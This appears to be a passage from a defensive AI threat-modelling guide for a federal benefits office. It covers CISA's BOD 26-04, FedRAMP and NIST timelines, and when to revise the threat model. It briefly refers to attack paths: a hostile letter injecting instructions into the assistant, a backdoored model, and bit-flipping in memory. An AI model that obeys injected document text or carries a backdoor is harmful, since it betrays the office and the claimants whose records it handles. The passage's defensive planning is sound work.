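The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04 on 10 June. It requires federal civilian agencies to fix high-risk software flaws quickly and lets them postpone less dangerous ones. Agencies judge a flaw by whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack and how much control it would give them. The directive does not bind contractors directly, but agencies must review their contracts with those that support or run agency systems, according to *CISA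 Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

The directive should help against the hostile neighbour, who needs an unpatched flaw. It does little about the backdoored model, because a backdoor in model weights normally has no patch.

FedRAMP (2026) brought its vulnerability rules forward because of the directive. It had planned to make them mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028, but cloud providers must now follow them from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP considers the monthly scans that most older services rely on insufficient. Under the new rules, a provider must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless it has evidence otherwise. A provider that is not ready can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, and FedRAMP will notify all agencies. After that date, FedRAMP will revoke the certification.

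The office should therefore ask its provider now whether it will be ready. Losing a certified service in March would be an availability problem much like losing a model, and a replacement could take months.

The vulnerability rules are part of the Consolidated Rules for 2026. Early adoption began on 4 July, and the rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026*. The consolidated rules require providers to send quarterly reports and notify customers of significant changes. The deadline for reporting some security incidents falls to as little as 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

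The office may have to wait for some of this. Under FedRAMP's timetable, existing services have until the first independent assessment they start after 1 January to comply with several rules, including those on significant changes and incidents. A contract can require the notices sooner.

An assessor using SAFE-AI records the results in a system security plan and lists unfinished repairs in a plan of action. The rules retire both documents for providers with the older Rev5 certification, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*. The office still needs a security plan for its own system, but it will have to find the tasks it has assigned to the provider elsewhere in the provider's certification package.

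FedRAMP will not accept applications for new Rev5 certifications after 11 June 2027. It says existing ones will remain active until at least 31 December 2028 unless it is directed otherwise, though Crowell & Moring describe that date as their planned end. On 1 December, FedRAMP announced initiatives to close out the remaining certifications, so an agency relying on one should check for a firmer date.

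Few services yet hold the newer 20x certification at the levels the office needs. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* reports that a service from the AI company Perplexity was the first to earn a full Class C certification under the new rules. If the office rates its medical records as high-impact, the threat model can help it choose and justify the compensating controls that a Class C service would need.

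NIST's control overlays for AI are much less advanced. When NIST renamed the project on 20 October, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still had only a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline from January 2026. NIST plans overlays for five uses. The outline covers predictive AI, which would include the office's classifier of incomplete letters. The assistant belongs under generative AI, which has no outline yet. Until NIST finishes, SAFE-AI is a reasonable substitute, although it is MITRE's work and not a federal requirement.

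The Cyber AI Profile is a separate project that applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It held three working sessions in April and May, and its *Cyber SI Profile* page says it is reviewing comments. NIST had planned to release the next version, an initial public draft, in 2026.

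The defence provisions are in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 gave the Defense Department 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI systems. Section 1513 requires a security framework for the AI that the department buys, which the department must then build into its contract rules. It also requires a progress report to Congress by the same June date. The public record does not make clear whether the department met either deadline, though it may have met them without publishing the results. Neither section places any obligation on the benefits office, but a defence contractor should ask its contracting officer for the current requirements.

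An office in another country could keep the same attack paths and scores but would map them to its own government's controls, such as those in Australia's Information Security Manual.

### When to revise the threat model

The office should write down the assumptions behind each score beside it. For example, the hostile letter has an impact of 2 because the assistant can only write summaries. If the assistant is given a tool that sends messages, that score has to change even if nobody has attacked the office. The office can check the whole list when the provider's quarterly report arrives, but some changes should prompt a revision at once.

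| Change | What to revise |
|---|---|
| The assistant gets a new tool or a new source of documents | The data-flow diagram, then the hostile letter's impact |
| The vendor replaces the model or keeps prompts for longer | The evaluation results, the backdoored model and the log |
| The provider gives notice of a significant change or moves the service to different machines | The hostile neighbour |
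| FedRAMP places the provider under a corrective action plan | The feasibility of every path that needs an unpatched flaw, and the plan for replacing the service |
| Researchers defeat a protection the office relies on, for example by flipping bits in high-bandwidth memory | The feasibility of the paths it blocked |
| The office starts handling claims from intelligence or military staff | The assumed attacker, and with it every feasibility score |
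| An incident or test reveals a path that is not in the model | The assets and boundaries as well as the scores |
| NIST publishes an overlay for AI assistants | The choice of controls, but not the attack paths |
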